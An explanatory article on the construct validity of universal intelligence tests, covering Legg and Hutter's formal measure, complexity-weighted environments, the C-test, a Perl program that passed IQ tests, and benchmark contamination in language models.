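# Construct validity of universal intelligence tests

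## What a universal intelligence test is

A universal intelligence test aims to place every kind of agent on a single scale of intelligence. An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards, such as a person, a chimpanzee or a computer program. The scale comes from the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot do, and is intended to be independent of the habits of any one species. Researchers began to build tests on this basis in the late 1990s. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence for arbitrary machines, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn that definition into a test an examiner could administer. The anYnt research project, which ran from 2009 to 2011, worked on putting such tests into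 practice. Its ultimate goal, according to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, was to measure apes, humans and machines "in a universal and practical way".

A single scale is useful only if its scores measure intelligence. In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which its scores reflect the trait it is supposed to measure. Universal tests raise the problem of construct validity especially clearly because their test-takers may have almost nothing in common.

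### Why IQ tests and the Turing test would not do

IQ tests compare people with one another. Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first modern one, gave children 30 short tasks and compared each child with others of the same age. The intelligence quotient, introduced later, divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern scores drop the division and place a person on a bell curve with a mean of 100. Both kinds of score measure a person relative to a group, and no such group exists for machines. Nobody can say which programs should go into the average, and next year's programs would shift it. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted an absolute measure.

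IQ tests also assume that the test-taker has abilities beyond answering IQ questions, which is true of people but can be false of programs. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small Perl program that scored reasonably well on many IQ tests but could do nothing else. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that most of the questions came in a handful of formats, such as filling in a missing letter or number, and that the program handled several of these formats separately.

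The best-known test for machines, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, has a different fault. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. Critics had long objected that this measures likeness to humans, since a machine must make typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic to pass. Machines were a long way from passing when Legg and Hutter repeated the objection in 2007, but they no longer are. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 five-minute games in which interrogators talked to a human and an AI system side by side. When the language model GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who used slang and knew the internet well, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time.

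That gap illustrates the critics' point. The persona instructions changed the model's manner but not its ability to reason, yet its score doubled. Interrogators probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. Jones and Bergen describe the test as at its core a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. This is worth knowing, but we learn little from it about the intelligence of a crow, or of a program that reasons well but doesn't sound human.

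Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, usually devise separate tests for each species because rats, for instance, learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through other senses. Separate tests suit the animals better but provide no common unit for comparing them.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An examiner cannot explain a task to a rat, and cannot assume that a program understands language either. Universal tests therefore use the animal trainer's method of rewarding the right behaviour. Reinforcement learning, the part of AI that deals with learning from rewards, provides a formal framework for this method. In this framework, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

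Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrate the loop with a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee faces three buttons and three cells, one of which holds a ball. The observation is the position of the ball, the action is the press of a button, and the reward is a banana or no banana. In this environment, the chimpanzee gets a banana whenever it presses the button that corresponds to the cell with the ball, and the ball then moves to a random cell. A chimpanzee that has worked out the rule earns a banana every round, while one that presses at random earns a banana in about one round out of three.

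Mathematically, the agent is a function, π, that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a function of the same type that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The framework does not restrict how the agent works internally, and it is broad enough that a board game, a maze or a number puzzle can each be an environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that has to discover the goal from rewards must both find out what the task is and solve it, so it is unclear from a low score which of the two went wrong.

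One agent that recurs in this field is Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm that dates from 1989. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and each entry is an estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking that action in that state. After every step the algorithm corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

Here s is the current state, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the next state. The last term is the highest estimate for that next state over all possible actions b. The number α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. For the chimpanzee's task the table has nine entries, three ball positions by three buttons. Q-learning would fill them in and soon play perfectly, but it has no way to represent "matching" and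 must learn each position separately, whereas a person might guess the third from the first two. A proof from 1992 shows that the estimates converge on the correct values if the algorithm keeps trying every action in every state and what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

### Complexity as the length of a program

If intelligence is success across many environments, a measure of it needs some way to decide how much each environment counts. The universal approach counts simple environments more, and it takes its notion of simplicity from algorithmic information theory, which equates the complexity of an object with the length of its shortest description. A string of a trillion zeros is long, but a very short program can print it. For a long irregular string of zeros and ones there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself. The Kolmogorov complexity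 of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x:

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

In this formula, p is a program, l(p) is its length, and U is the reference machine, meaning the universal computer or programming language that runs the programs. Changing the reference machine changes the lengths, but never by more than a fixed constant, because any universal machine can run a translator for any other. A computable environment is itself a program, so it has a complexity too.

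No program can compute K for every string. Running all programs from the shortest upwards until one prints x fails because some programs run forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones will. A proof by contradiction rules out every other method too. Suppose a program of a million bits could compute K. A slightly longer program could then use it to search all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least two million bits. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs are shorter than that. But the program that prints it is little more than a million bits long, so the string's complexity can't be two million bits or more.

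The usual way round this is a variant due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, written Kt, which charges for running time as well as length:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log time(p) }

Time means the number of computing steps that p takes to produce x. Including time in Kt makes the search for the best program finite. A program that contains x and prints it always exists, and it sets an upper limit on Kt. Any better program must be short enough and fast enough to stay below that limit, so an examiner can run every candidate for a limited time and then stop. Hernández-Orallo's C-test of the late 1990s used Kt to grade letter series like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j has a Kt of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a Kt of 12. It interleaves a run forwards through every second letter with a run backwards from the end of the alphabet, and the next letter is g.

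### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter began from some ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists and others, and took from them a common core: intelligence is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then put each part of that phrase into symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum Σ runs over every environment μ in a set E, which contains all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ over an endless session. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit in the environment's shortest program. A 10-bit program gives a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The weights add up to no more than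 1, which keeps Υ between 0 and 1.

The chimpanzee's task does not qualify for the set E as it stands, because the total number of bananas would grow without limit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe fix this by halving the reward for a correct press each round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. An agent that always matches the ball then earns a total reward of 1, and a robot that always presses the first button has an expected total of 1/3.

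The environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal positive weights would not add up to a finite sum. Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but nobody thinks 58 is the more intelligent answer. A measure that gives more weight to simple environments will, on average, reward agents that prefer simple explanations.

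The formula ranks simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level, also scores low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine can do nothing in the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, much like Q-learning without the foresight, scores higher than both. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest because it is defined to maximise Υ. Legg and Hutter were less sure about people. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, so they wondered whether a person's universal intelligence would be all that high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, and wrote that it was hard to know without experiments.

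### Two meanings of "universal"

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "universal" in this literature. The older, technical meaning refers to universal computers and to the "universal distribution", which assigns weights of 2^(−K) and so favours whatever a short program can generate. In the sense that the anYnt project adopted, a universal test is one that an examiner could give to any individual of any kind.

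A test can have either property without the other. The C-test drew its letter series from a version of the universal distribution, but a chimpanzee could not take it, while a simple maze with food at the end could test ants, rats, people and robots without any appeal to program lengths. Legg and Hutter's measure has the first property by definition and the second in principle, since the formula applies to anything that sends and receives signals. But the second property is a practical matter, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that it depends on separating the task from the interface. The task must be exactly the same for every test-taker, while the interface, the form in which the test-taker receives observations and rewards and sends actions, must suit each one. The aim is to score even agents that plainly lack the ability being tested, so a flea should be able to get a score for sudoku,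 if only a very low one.

### From a definition to a test

Legg and Hutter said explicitly that Υ is a definition and that nobody can administer it as a test. The formula contains two infinite sums, one over environments and another, inside V, over the rounds of interaction within each environment. The weights depend on K, which no program can compute, and on the reference machine, which the formula does not specify. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that, in practice, a computable environment may take hours or centuries to respond to a single action.

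Legg and Hutter did not think this counted against their definition, and compared it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, and in practice they check for a finite number of regularities. A sequence that passes every check may still contain a pattern, but that is a reason to improve the checks and keep the definition. Legg and Hutter sketched a similar test for intelligence, which generates programs at random, runs the agent in the environment that each one describes, and weights the results by complexity. The analogy is fair up to a point. It also implies that someone can accept the definition without accepting any particular test, because a test-builder has to settle at least five matters that the formula either leaves open or settles in a way nobody can carry out.

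The first is the environment class, the set of environments from which the test may draw. Many computable environments are useless for testing, such as those that give the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit only environments in which the agent can always affect its reward within a set number of actions. This excludes ordinary draughts unless the scoring is changed, because a player can reach positions where every next move loses. The class also determines which abilities the test measures. If actions can affect rewards but not what the agent observes next, the test measures prediction but not planning.

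The next component is the environment distribution, which sets the probability of drawing each environment in the class. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace K with a variant of Kt, the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time within the session. This measure is computable and makes slow environments rare. Scores depend on both the weighting and the reference machine.

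Session length can reverse the ranking of the same two agents. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and keeps to it, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the second leads with 936 points to about 900. Anyone designing a practical test must also decide whether to count rounds or seconds, which matters a good deal when comparing a person with a computer.

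The interface can also affect how well a subject does on a test. Stephen Hawking, who could answer only slowly and through a machine, would have struggled with a conventional intelligence test for reasons unrelated to his intelligence. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. This rule is sensible but hard to apply across species, because a pattern that is obvious on a screen may be hard to recognize as a string of symbols, even when both carry the same information.

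The last component is aggregation, which combines many rewards into one score. If all rewards are positive, even a random agent accumulates points over the session. If the total is capped at 1, most of it tends to be awarded in the first few rounds, which favours hasty agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore let rewards range from −1 to 1, require a random agent's expected score to be zero, and take the average reward per round. When testing an ape, the examiner might give no fruit for a reward in the lowest third of that range, one piece for the middle third and two for the top third. Their full proposal also adjusts the difficulty to the test-taker during the session, and an examiner can stop the test at any time, which is why the project's name includes "anytime".

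### What Legg and Hutter required of a test

Legg and Hutter compared eleven tests and definitions of intelligence, including their own, against a list of desirable properties. They wanted a test to be valid, formal, fully defined and practical to run. It should be informative, meaning that it gives a number or set of numbers on an absolute scale, and dynamic, meaning that it takes direct account of learning over time. It should cover a range from very low to superhuman intelligence and be general enough to apply to a fly as well as a learning algorithm. It should be free of bias towards any culture or species, independent of the opinions of human judges, and based on foundations that new technology will not overturn. It should also be universal, by which they meant here not centred on humans.

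An examiner can check much of this list by reading a test's specification, but not the test's validity. Legg and Hutter argued that their own definition was valid because it starts from a mainstream informal idea of intelligence and each step from that idea to the formula is reasonable, so the formula describes something that deserves the name. That argument doesn't automatically carry over to a finite test, which has its own class of environments, weights, clock and interface. Its scores might track intelligence, or they might track speed, familiarity with screens or a talent for small, repetitive worlds. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a short survey from the same month, Legg and Hutter (2007) write that a test "should capture intelligence and not some related quantity".

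## Measuring intelligence versus measuring something correlated with it

Scores on a universal intelligence test might follow intelligence closely in one kind of agent and have little to do with it in another. Shoe size is related to reading ability in this way. Among schoolchildren, older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, so a teacher with only a ruler could sort primary school pupils into better and worse readers with much better accuracy than chance. But the ruler doesn't measure reading, and it would be useless for sorting adults, whose feet have stopped growing.

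### Validity, reliability and prediction

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook co-published by the American Psychological Association, defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. Validity is therefore a property of an interpretation, and the handbook rejects the phrase "the validity of the test". For example, a child's foot length is a valid basis for choosing shoes but not books. Construct validity concerns the interpretation that scores reflect a construct, the unobserved trait the test is meant to measure, rather than something else.

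If agent A scores higher than agent B on a universal test, the result is meant to be interpreted as showing that A is more intelligent, whatever A and B are. Evidence that the test ranks people correctly supports only part of that interpretation. According to the APA handbook, strong evidence for one part of an interpretation does not reduce the need for evidence for the rest.

Reliability is different from validity. A reliable test gives much the same result when it is repeated, or when one half of its questions is compared with the other half. The teacher's ruler is extremely reliable. A program that involves no chance and keeps no memory of earlier sessions will give the same answers every time it takes a test, so the test will be reliable whatever it measures. An unreliable test can't measure anything well, but a reliable one may measure the wrong thing, and making a test more reliable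 can even make it less valid. Scores on a hundred letter-series questions would be more consistent with one another than scores on a mixture of series, mazes and word problems, but the questions would cover less of what most people mean by intelligence.

A test can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows why it works. If an employer finds that people who do well at a wooden block puzzle turn out to be good workers, the correlation is enough to justify using the puzzle to predict performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the paper that made the concept famous, describe a hypothetical test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. A claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence,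 because the test might instead measure academic ambition. In that case, a threat to the students' money should produce a different result.

### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called the whole set of laws a nomological network. Some of these laws connect constructs with one another, and others connect constructs with observable things. Researchers validate a test by adding the claim "these scores reflect the construct" to the network, deriving predictions from it, and checking whether they come true.

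In the anxiety example, the test also correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' friends and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. Psychologists now call this convergent evidence, because different measures of the same construct agree. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims. This discriminant evidence makes it unlikely that the test measures ambition. A test of intelligence needs both kinds of evidence, since we would also expect it to correlate with another intelligence test if both measured, say, schooling.

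Correlations sometimes allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in test scores the construct accounts for. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a proposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the proportion of variation two measures share, so at least 16% of the variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a practical problem that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36%, which puts that share between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl wanted statements of this sort rather than a verdict that a test "is valid", but few psychologists have supplied them. As Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, the construct validity of many popular measures is still unknown.

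Another check is a known-groups comparison, which tests whether scores differ between groups expected to differ in the trait. For example, church members and people who did not attend church scored differently on a scale of attitudes to the church. Churchgoing isn't the same as a favourable attitude, so the groups should overlap, and too perfect a separation would be suspicious. But no difference at all would have seriously challenged the scale. For a universal test, the obvious known groups are people and very simple programs.

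Yet a measure can come to correct the ordinary judgements it was first checked against, as Cronbach and Meehl illustrate with the thermometer. People first judged hot and cold by touch. They then found that a column of mercury mostly agreed with touch, that observers agreed well about its readings, and that the readings made other regularities more precise, such as samples of the same substance melting at nearly the same temperature. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why the mercury expanded, and nobody now thinks a thermometer is faulty because it gives the same reading for a metal railing and a wooden one when the metal feels colder. Intelligence tests had a smaller success of the same kind. Binet's scale won acceptance because it tended to agree with teachers' judgements, but by the 1950s, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, a psychologist would ask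 what had misled the teachers.

People came to trust thermometers over their sense of touch because thermometer readings improved many other predictions. If a universal test ranks a simple program above a person, a defender of the test can cite this history to argue that perhaps we should trust the test over our intuition. To justify the same trust, the test's scores would have to predict things about people, animals and programs that ordinary judgement gets wrong, such as which of them will learn a new task fastest. Physicists also speak of the temperature of the sun and of the air in a room, which they measure by entirely different methods, because one theory relates both measurements to the same quantity. This is the best precedent for a scale that covers crows and computer programs, and it gives an idea of how much theory such a scale needs.

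Researchers may also disagree about whether a test is valid because they define the construct differently. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. The same could easily happen with intelligence. If one researcher takes it to mean the efficient pursuit of rewards in any environment and another thinks it also includes understanding what one is doing, they may never agree on whether a universal test is valid. Test-builders can at least state which laws they think intelligence obeys, so that others know what they would have to accept.

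### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, identifies two main threats to construct validity. One is construct under-representation, in which a test misses important parts of the construct. A test of anxiety that records only heart rate and sweating, for example, leaves out what anxious people think and feel. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores differ because of something other than the construct. Messick held that both threats are present in every test.

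Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. A science exam with long, difficult passages gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of science deserves. A music student who happens to have practised the piece set for a sight-reading exam gets a mark that is too high. On a universal test, an ape that cannot easily work the touchscreen likewise scores too low, and a program with the solution already written into it scores too high.

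What counts as irrelevant depends on where one draws the boundaries of the construct, which Messick admits is contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader competence that includes communication. Speed raises the same difficulty for universal tests. Legg and Hutter's formula does not account for how long an agent thinks before it acts, so a difference in scores due to speed alone would be irrelevant on their definition. Someone who thinks that quick thinking is part of intelligence would say the test should measure that difference.

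Messick also treated how far a score's meaning holds across groups of people as a permanent empirical question. A test-builder who includes apes and algorithms has to answer it for groups that differ much more.

### Whether the trait exists and causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, objected that validity theory had become too concerned with meaning and correlation. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. Measuring children's feet with a ruler is not a valid test of their reading, however high the correlation, because better reading does not make their feet grow.

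For a universal test to be valid, people, crows and programs must all have the same attribute in different amounts, and those differences must produce the differences in their scores. These conditions are hard to meet. If people did well because they reasoned, crows because of inherited habits and programs because of look-up tables, the scores would have no common cause, and the test would not measure a single attribute.

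Legg and Hutter's measure fits this account rather awkwardly. Υ is a weighted sum of how well an agent would do in every environment, and a sum does not cause its terms. Υ could still be an indicator of something inside the agent that causes its success across environments. That may well be right for agents with some general ability to learn, but the formula does not restrict how an agent works, so it gives no reason to think that the cause is the same in all agents.

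The causal account also has a weakness, because it gives examiners no procedure for checking whether its two conditions hold. Researchers still have to gather correlations, compare groups and study how test-takers arrive at their answers. Cronbach and Meehl's methods therefore remain useful even to someone who prefers Borsboom and colleagues' definition.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

In 1922, during a public dispute in the United States over the army's intelligence tests, the journalist Walter Lippmann objected to treating such tests like a ruler or a pair of scales. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) observed that people have learned to isolate length and weight in anything that has them, whether soldiers, bricks or molecules of chlorine. A universal test would have to do the same for intelligence.

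A year later, the psychologist Edwin Boring offered a way round the difficulty in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). He pointed out that people differ widely in their scores, that they cannot change them much by trying harder, and that a different intelligence test finds roughly the same differences among the same people. He proposed to start from these facts and define intelligence as whatever the tests test. This is a form of operationalism, the view that the procedure for measuring something defines the thing measured.

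The proposal had some appeal when the tests largely agreed and everyone who took them was human, but it works badly for universal tests. Lengthening a session can reverse the order of two agents, and a strict operationalist would have to say that there are two kinds of intelligence, one for each session length. The proposal also means that no result could count against a test. A program that can only answer IQ questions, but beats most people on an IQ test, would by definition be more intelligent than most people. Cronbach and Meehl made a related point about hunger, which a researcher can define as the number of hours since an animal last ate. Anyone interested in the animal's need for food will object that an animal that has been running all day needs more than one that has been asleep. We can recognise this problem only because we mean more by "hunger" than a number of hours.

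### The definition and the estimate

Whether Υ, the universal intelligence measure, captures intelligence is easy to confuse with whether a particular finite test estimates Υ well. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that having a definition of intelligence does not mean that anyone can use it to evaluate intelligence. A test can also be useful without estimating Υ. An IQ test, for example, may rank people by intelligence quite well but estimate Υ very badly, because it samples a tiny and peculiar set of tasks.

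Whether a test estimates Υ is largely a question of sampling. In the terms of the 1950s it is a matter of content validity: the test-builder defines a universe of tasks and shows that the test is a fair sample from it. Suppose, generously, that an examiner could draw environments at random with probabilities proportional to their weights in the formula, and could observe an agent's true expected reward in each one. The average reward would then estimate Υ, apart from a fixed scaling factor. All these rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and the average over n environments has a standard error of at most

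0.5 / √n

The standard error is at most 0.05 with 100 environments and at most 0.005 with 10,000. Short sessions, a restricted environment class or an awkward interface would also add errors to the estimate, and these would not shrink as the number of environments grows.

Testing an agent in more environments can make an estimate of Υ more precise, but it cannot settle whether Υ is intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a test-builder can rely on sampling only after accepting that the universe of tasks defines the thing to be measured. If people do not accept this, the test needs construct validation. Legg and Hutter's step-by-step defence of their formula is a respectable argument about what "intelligence" means, but Cronbach and Meehl would also have wanted predictions that could fail.

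The distinction matters most when a result looks wrong. In an anYnt experiment, people scored no better on a universal test than Q-learning, and the scores alone do not show why. The finite test may be a poor estimate of Υ. The test may estimate Υ well enough, but Υ may differ from intelligence. Or the result may be correct, and people may be less intelligent, in a general sense, than they tend to think.

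### The C-test and a program of 960 lines

The C-test seemed to provide early evidence that the mathematical approach measured the right construct. In an ordinary IQ test, the difficulty of a question depends on how many people in a sample can answer it. For the C-test, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado calculated the difficulty of each letter series from the theory, before anyone had tried to solve it. They used series with complexities from 7 to 14, because those below 7 looked trivial and those above 14 were very hard even for them. For example, the series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12.

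In 1998 they reported giving the test to a group of people who also took IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote in 2012 that the two sets of scores "strongly correlated", but did not give the coefficient. The result was encouraging because a test based on the theory of computation had agreed with tests that psychologists had refined on people for most of a century. The test's designers now saw intelligence as a precise mathematical concept as well as what IQ tests measure.

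Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that the evidence was weaker than it may sound. They describe the experimental procedure as amateur and add that scores on many other difficult tasks would also correlate with IQ. People who do well on one demanding mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that many psychologists explain by a general factor of intelligence, or *g*. A correlation between letter series and IQ therefore provides convergent evidence but little discriminant evidence. It is also less surprising because some IQ tests include letter series.

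Five years later, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a program made up of about 960 lines of Perl and a list of 25,143 words. Many of the lines were blank, comments or code for handling text. Pritika Sanghi wrote it as a third-year undergraduate project that took about a quarter of a semester's work. The program scored above 100, the human average, on some IQ tests, and it could pass tests that were new to it.

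The program tried a stock of patterns. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, it checked whether each step added the same number, and given 3, 6, 12, 24, whether each step multiplied by the same factor. It also checked for squares, cubes, the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and some hybrids. In the harder-looking series 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, the successive differences are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the next difference is 13 and the answer is 32. For questions that asked for a prefix or suffix to complete several words, the program used its word list. For each format that Sanghi had not covered, it received the average score for a random guess.

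The C-test fared no better than IQ tests as a measure of intelligence. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the program solved some series of high complexity and could score slightly better than people overall. They write that their research plan "was hit by a fatal torpedo", though they maintain that the link between series problems and the mathematical theory of inference survived. Both statements are fair. The theory assigns a complexity to each series, and the program's success doesn't change those values. But a solver can continue a complex series without discovering its pattern, as the program did by using patterns that Sanghi had discovered beforehand and stored in it.

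The APA handbook calls the evidence that would expose this "evidence from response processes." If a test is meant to assess mathematical reasoning, an examiner needs to know whether test-takers are reasoning about the problem or following a routine that works only for questions of that type. With Sanghi's program, the examiner can find out by reading the code.

### Why a correlation among people need not hold for machines

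The program did not show that IQ tests fail to measure intelligence in people. Nearly everyone who takes an IQ test can also follow a conversation, learn a new game and find the way home. Because these abilities hardly vary among the people who take it, the test does not need to measure them for a high score to be a reliable sign of a capable mind. A program may lack these abilities altogether, and its score would not show this. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that regular IQ tests leave out elements of intelligence that almost all humans share.

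Psychologists have an exact condition for comparing scores across groups, called measurement invariance. If θ stands for a test-taker's true level of the trait, a test is invariant when

P(score | θ, group) = P(score | θ)

In words, once we know someone's level of the trait, knowing which group they belong to tells us nothing more about the score they are likely to get. Equal scores then mean the same thing in every group. A simple model shows what happens when the condition fails:

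score = a + b · θ + e

Here a is the score of a test-taker with θ = 0, b is the number of points that each unit of the trait adds, and e covers luck and all other influences. Suppose that among people θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that a is 100 and b is 12, and that e has a standard deviation of 9. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 9²) = 15, like real IQ scores, and their correlation with the trait is 12/15, or 0.8, which psychologists would consider very good.

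The scores of programs like Sanghi's depend on how many question formats the programmer has covered, so for them b is 0 and a is whatever score the programmer has achieved, say 105. A person who scores 105 is probably a little above average, with a best estimate of θ = 0.27 under the model, but the same score from one of these programs provides no information about θ. The correlation of 0.8 is still correct, but it doesn't reveal this problem because it comes entirely from people. Adding one such program to a sample of a thousand people would hardly change the correlation.

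Researchers can look for failures of invariance among human groups by checking whether particular questions are unusually hard for one group compared with others at the same level of the trait. This is difficult for machines because correlations are calculated over a population, and there is no agreed population of machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that a programmer could write a program that fails all the easy questions and answers all the hard ones.

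They also argue that how closely a task relates to *g* in people does not predict how hard it is for machines. Computers are good at arithmetic, which is fairly weakly related to *g*, and Sanghi's program was good at series completion, which is strongly related to it. Reading distorted letters probably has little to do with *g*, yet computers of the time were so bad at it that websites used it to keep them out. *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, by Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), adds the example of reaction time. People who react faster when choosing between signals tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but nobody would conclude that a faster processor makes a computer more intelligent.

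Besold and colleagues find serious reasons to doubt that passing a human intelligence test is either necessary or sufficient for a machine to be intelligent. An intelligent machine might fail because it cannot handle the language or format of the questions, and an unintelligent one might pass because someone wrote it specifically to pass. IQ scores also give positions within the human population, so it is unclear what an IQ of 524 would mean. With a standard deviation of 15, that is 28 standard deviations above average, while the highest score expected among eight billion people is about 195.

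### Detterman's challenge

In February 2011 IBM's program Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the psychologist Douglas Detterman responded with a challenge in the journal *Intelligence*. He offered to assemble, with the journal's editorial board and other intelligence researchers, a battery of tests that would give a computer an IQ score. Programmers could know the types of test in advance at the first level but not at the second, and only a computer that passed the second level could count as truly intelligent. Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge in the near future.

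Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that someone already had. Sanghi's program clearly belonged to the first level, and they thought it came close to the second because it could pass tests that were new to it. They argued that a similar program with the budget of Watson or Deep Blue would do well on a very wide range of IQ tests. They agreed that the psychologists could find tests that the average person would pass and the program would fail, but someone would then improve the program and the psychologists would have to choose again. Website designers have the same problem with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters used to tell people from software, which have to be replaced whenever software can read them. A battery of tests chosen this way would distinguish people from the machines of a particular year, and there is no reason it should also be the best measure of intelligence in people.

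This is a better reply to a careless version of Detterman's proposal than to a careful one. His second level was meant to exclude programs written for known formats. How close Sanghi's program came to that level is debatable, because the formats were familiar even when the questions were new. A more demanding version already existed in psychometric AI, a research programme that Bringsjord and Schimanski launched in 2003. It counts an agent as intelligent only if it does well on all established tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill.

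In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2017) surveyed about thirty programs that had taken intelligence tests since the 1960s, half of them from 2011 or later. Very few could attempt more than one kind of test, and many had part or most of the solution built in. A broad battery of tests makes this kind of cheating harder, but it is still open to what they call the "big switch" approach, in which a small program recognises the type of each problem and passes it to a specialist routine. They recommend a large and varied collection of problem generators that can produce new kinds of problem as well as new examples of old ones.

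Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded instead that machines need universal tests. They considered IQ tests a very good instrument for people. For an unknown machine, about which an examiner can assume nothing, they wanted tasks whose difficulty is calculated from theory rather than from human results. The C-test already met that requirement, but the same small program had beaten people on it. Calculating difficulty in advance removes the dependence on a human sample but does not prevent a programmer from building in the answers.

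### Language models and IQ questions

Large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous quantities of it, are not built just to pass IQ tests and can do many other things, so the most damaging fact about Sanghi's program does not apply to them. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they score above the human average on many benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare them. But Kearns argues that researchers too often treat a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself. Training data may include the test questions, and trivial changes, such as rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can alter the results sharply.

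IQ questions are especially vulnerable to the first problem. Psychologists keep some professional tests secret so people cannot practise on them, but many others are public. Practice raises people's scores by a limited amount, and Besold and colleagues saw no reason to expect the same limit in machines. A model that was trained on a matrix puzzle, or on similar ones, is like the student who already knows the piece of music, and benefits from what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness.

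Training on test questions can improve the ability being tested as well as the score. Cronbach and Meehl borrowed a distinction from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises a pupil's test scores and also improves the pupil's schoolwork, the rise in scores reflects a real gain. If only the scores rise, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Researchers can make the same comparison with a language model by training it on one family of puzzles and checking whether it improves at unfamiliar problems that call for the same reasoning.

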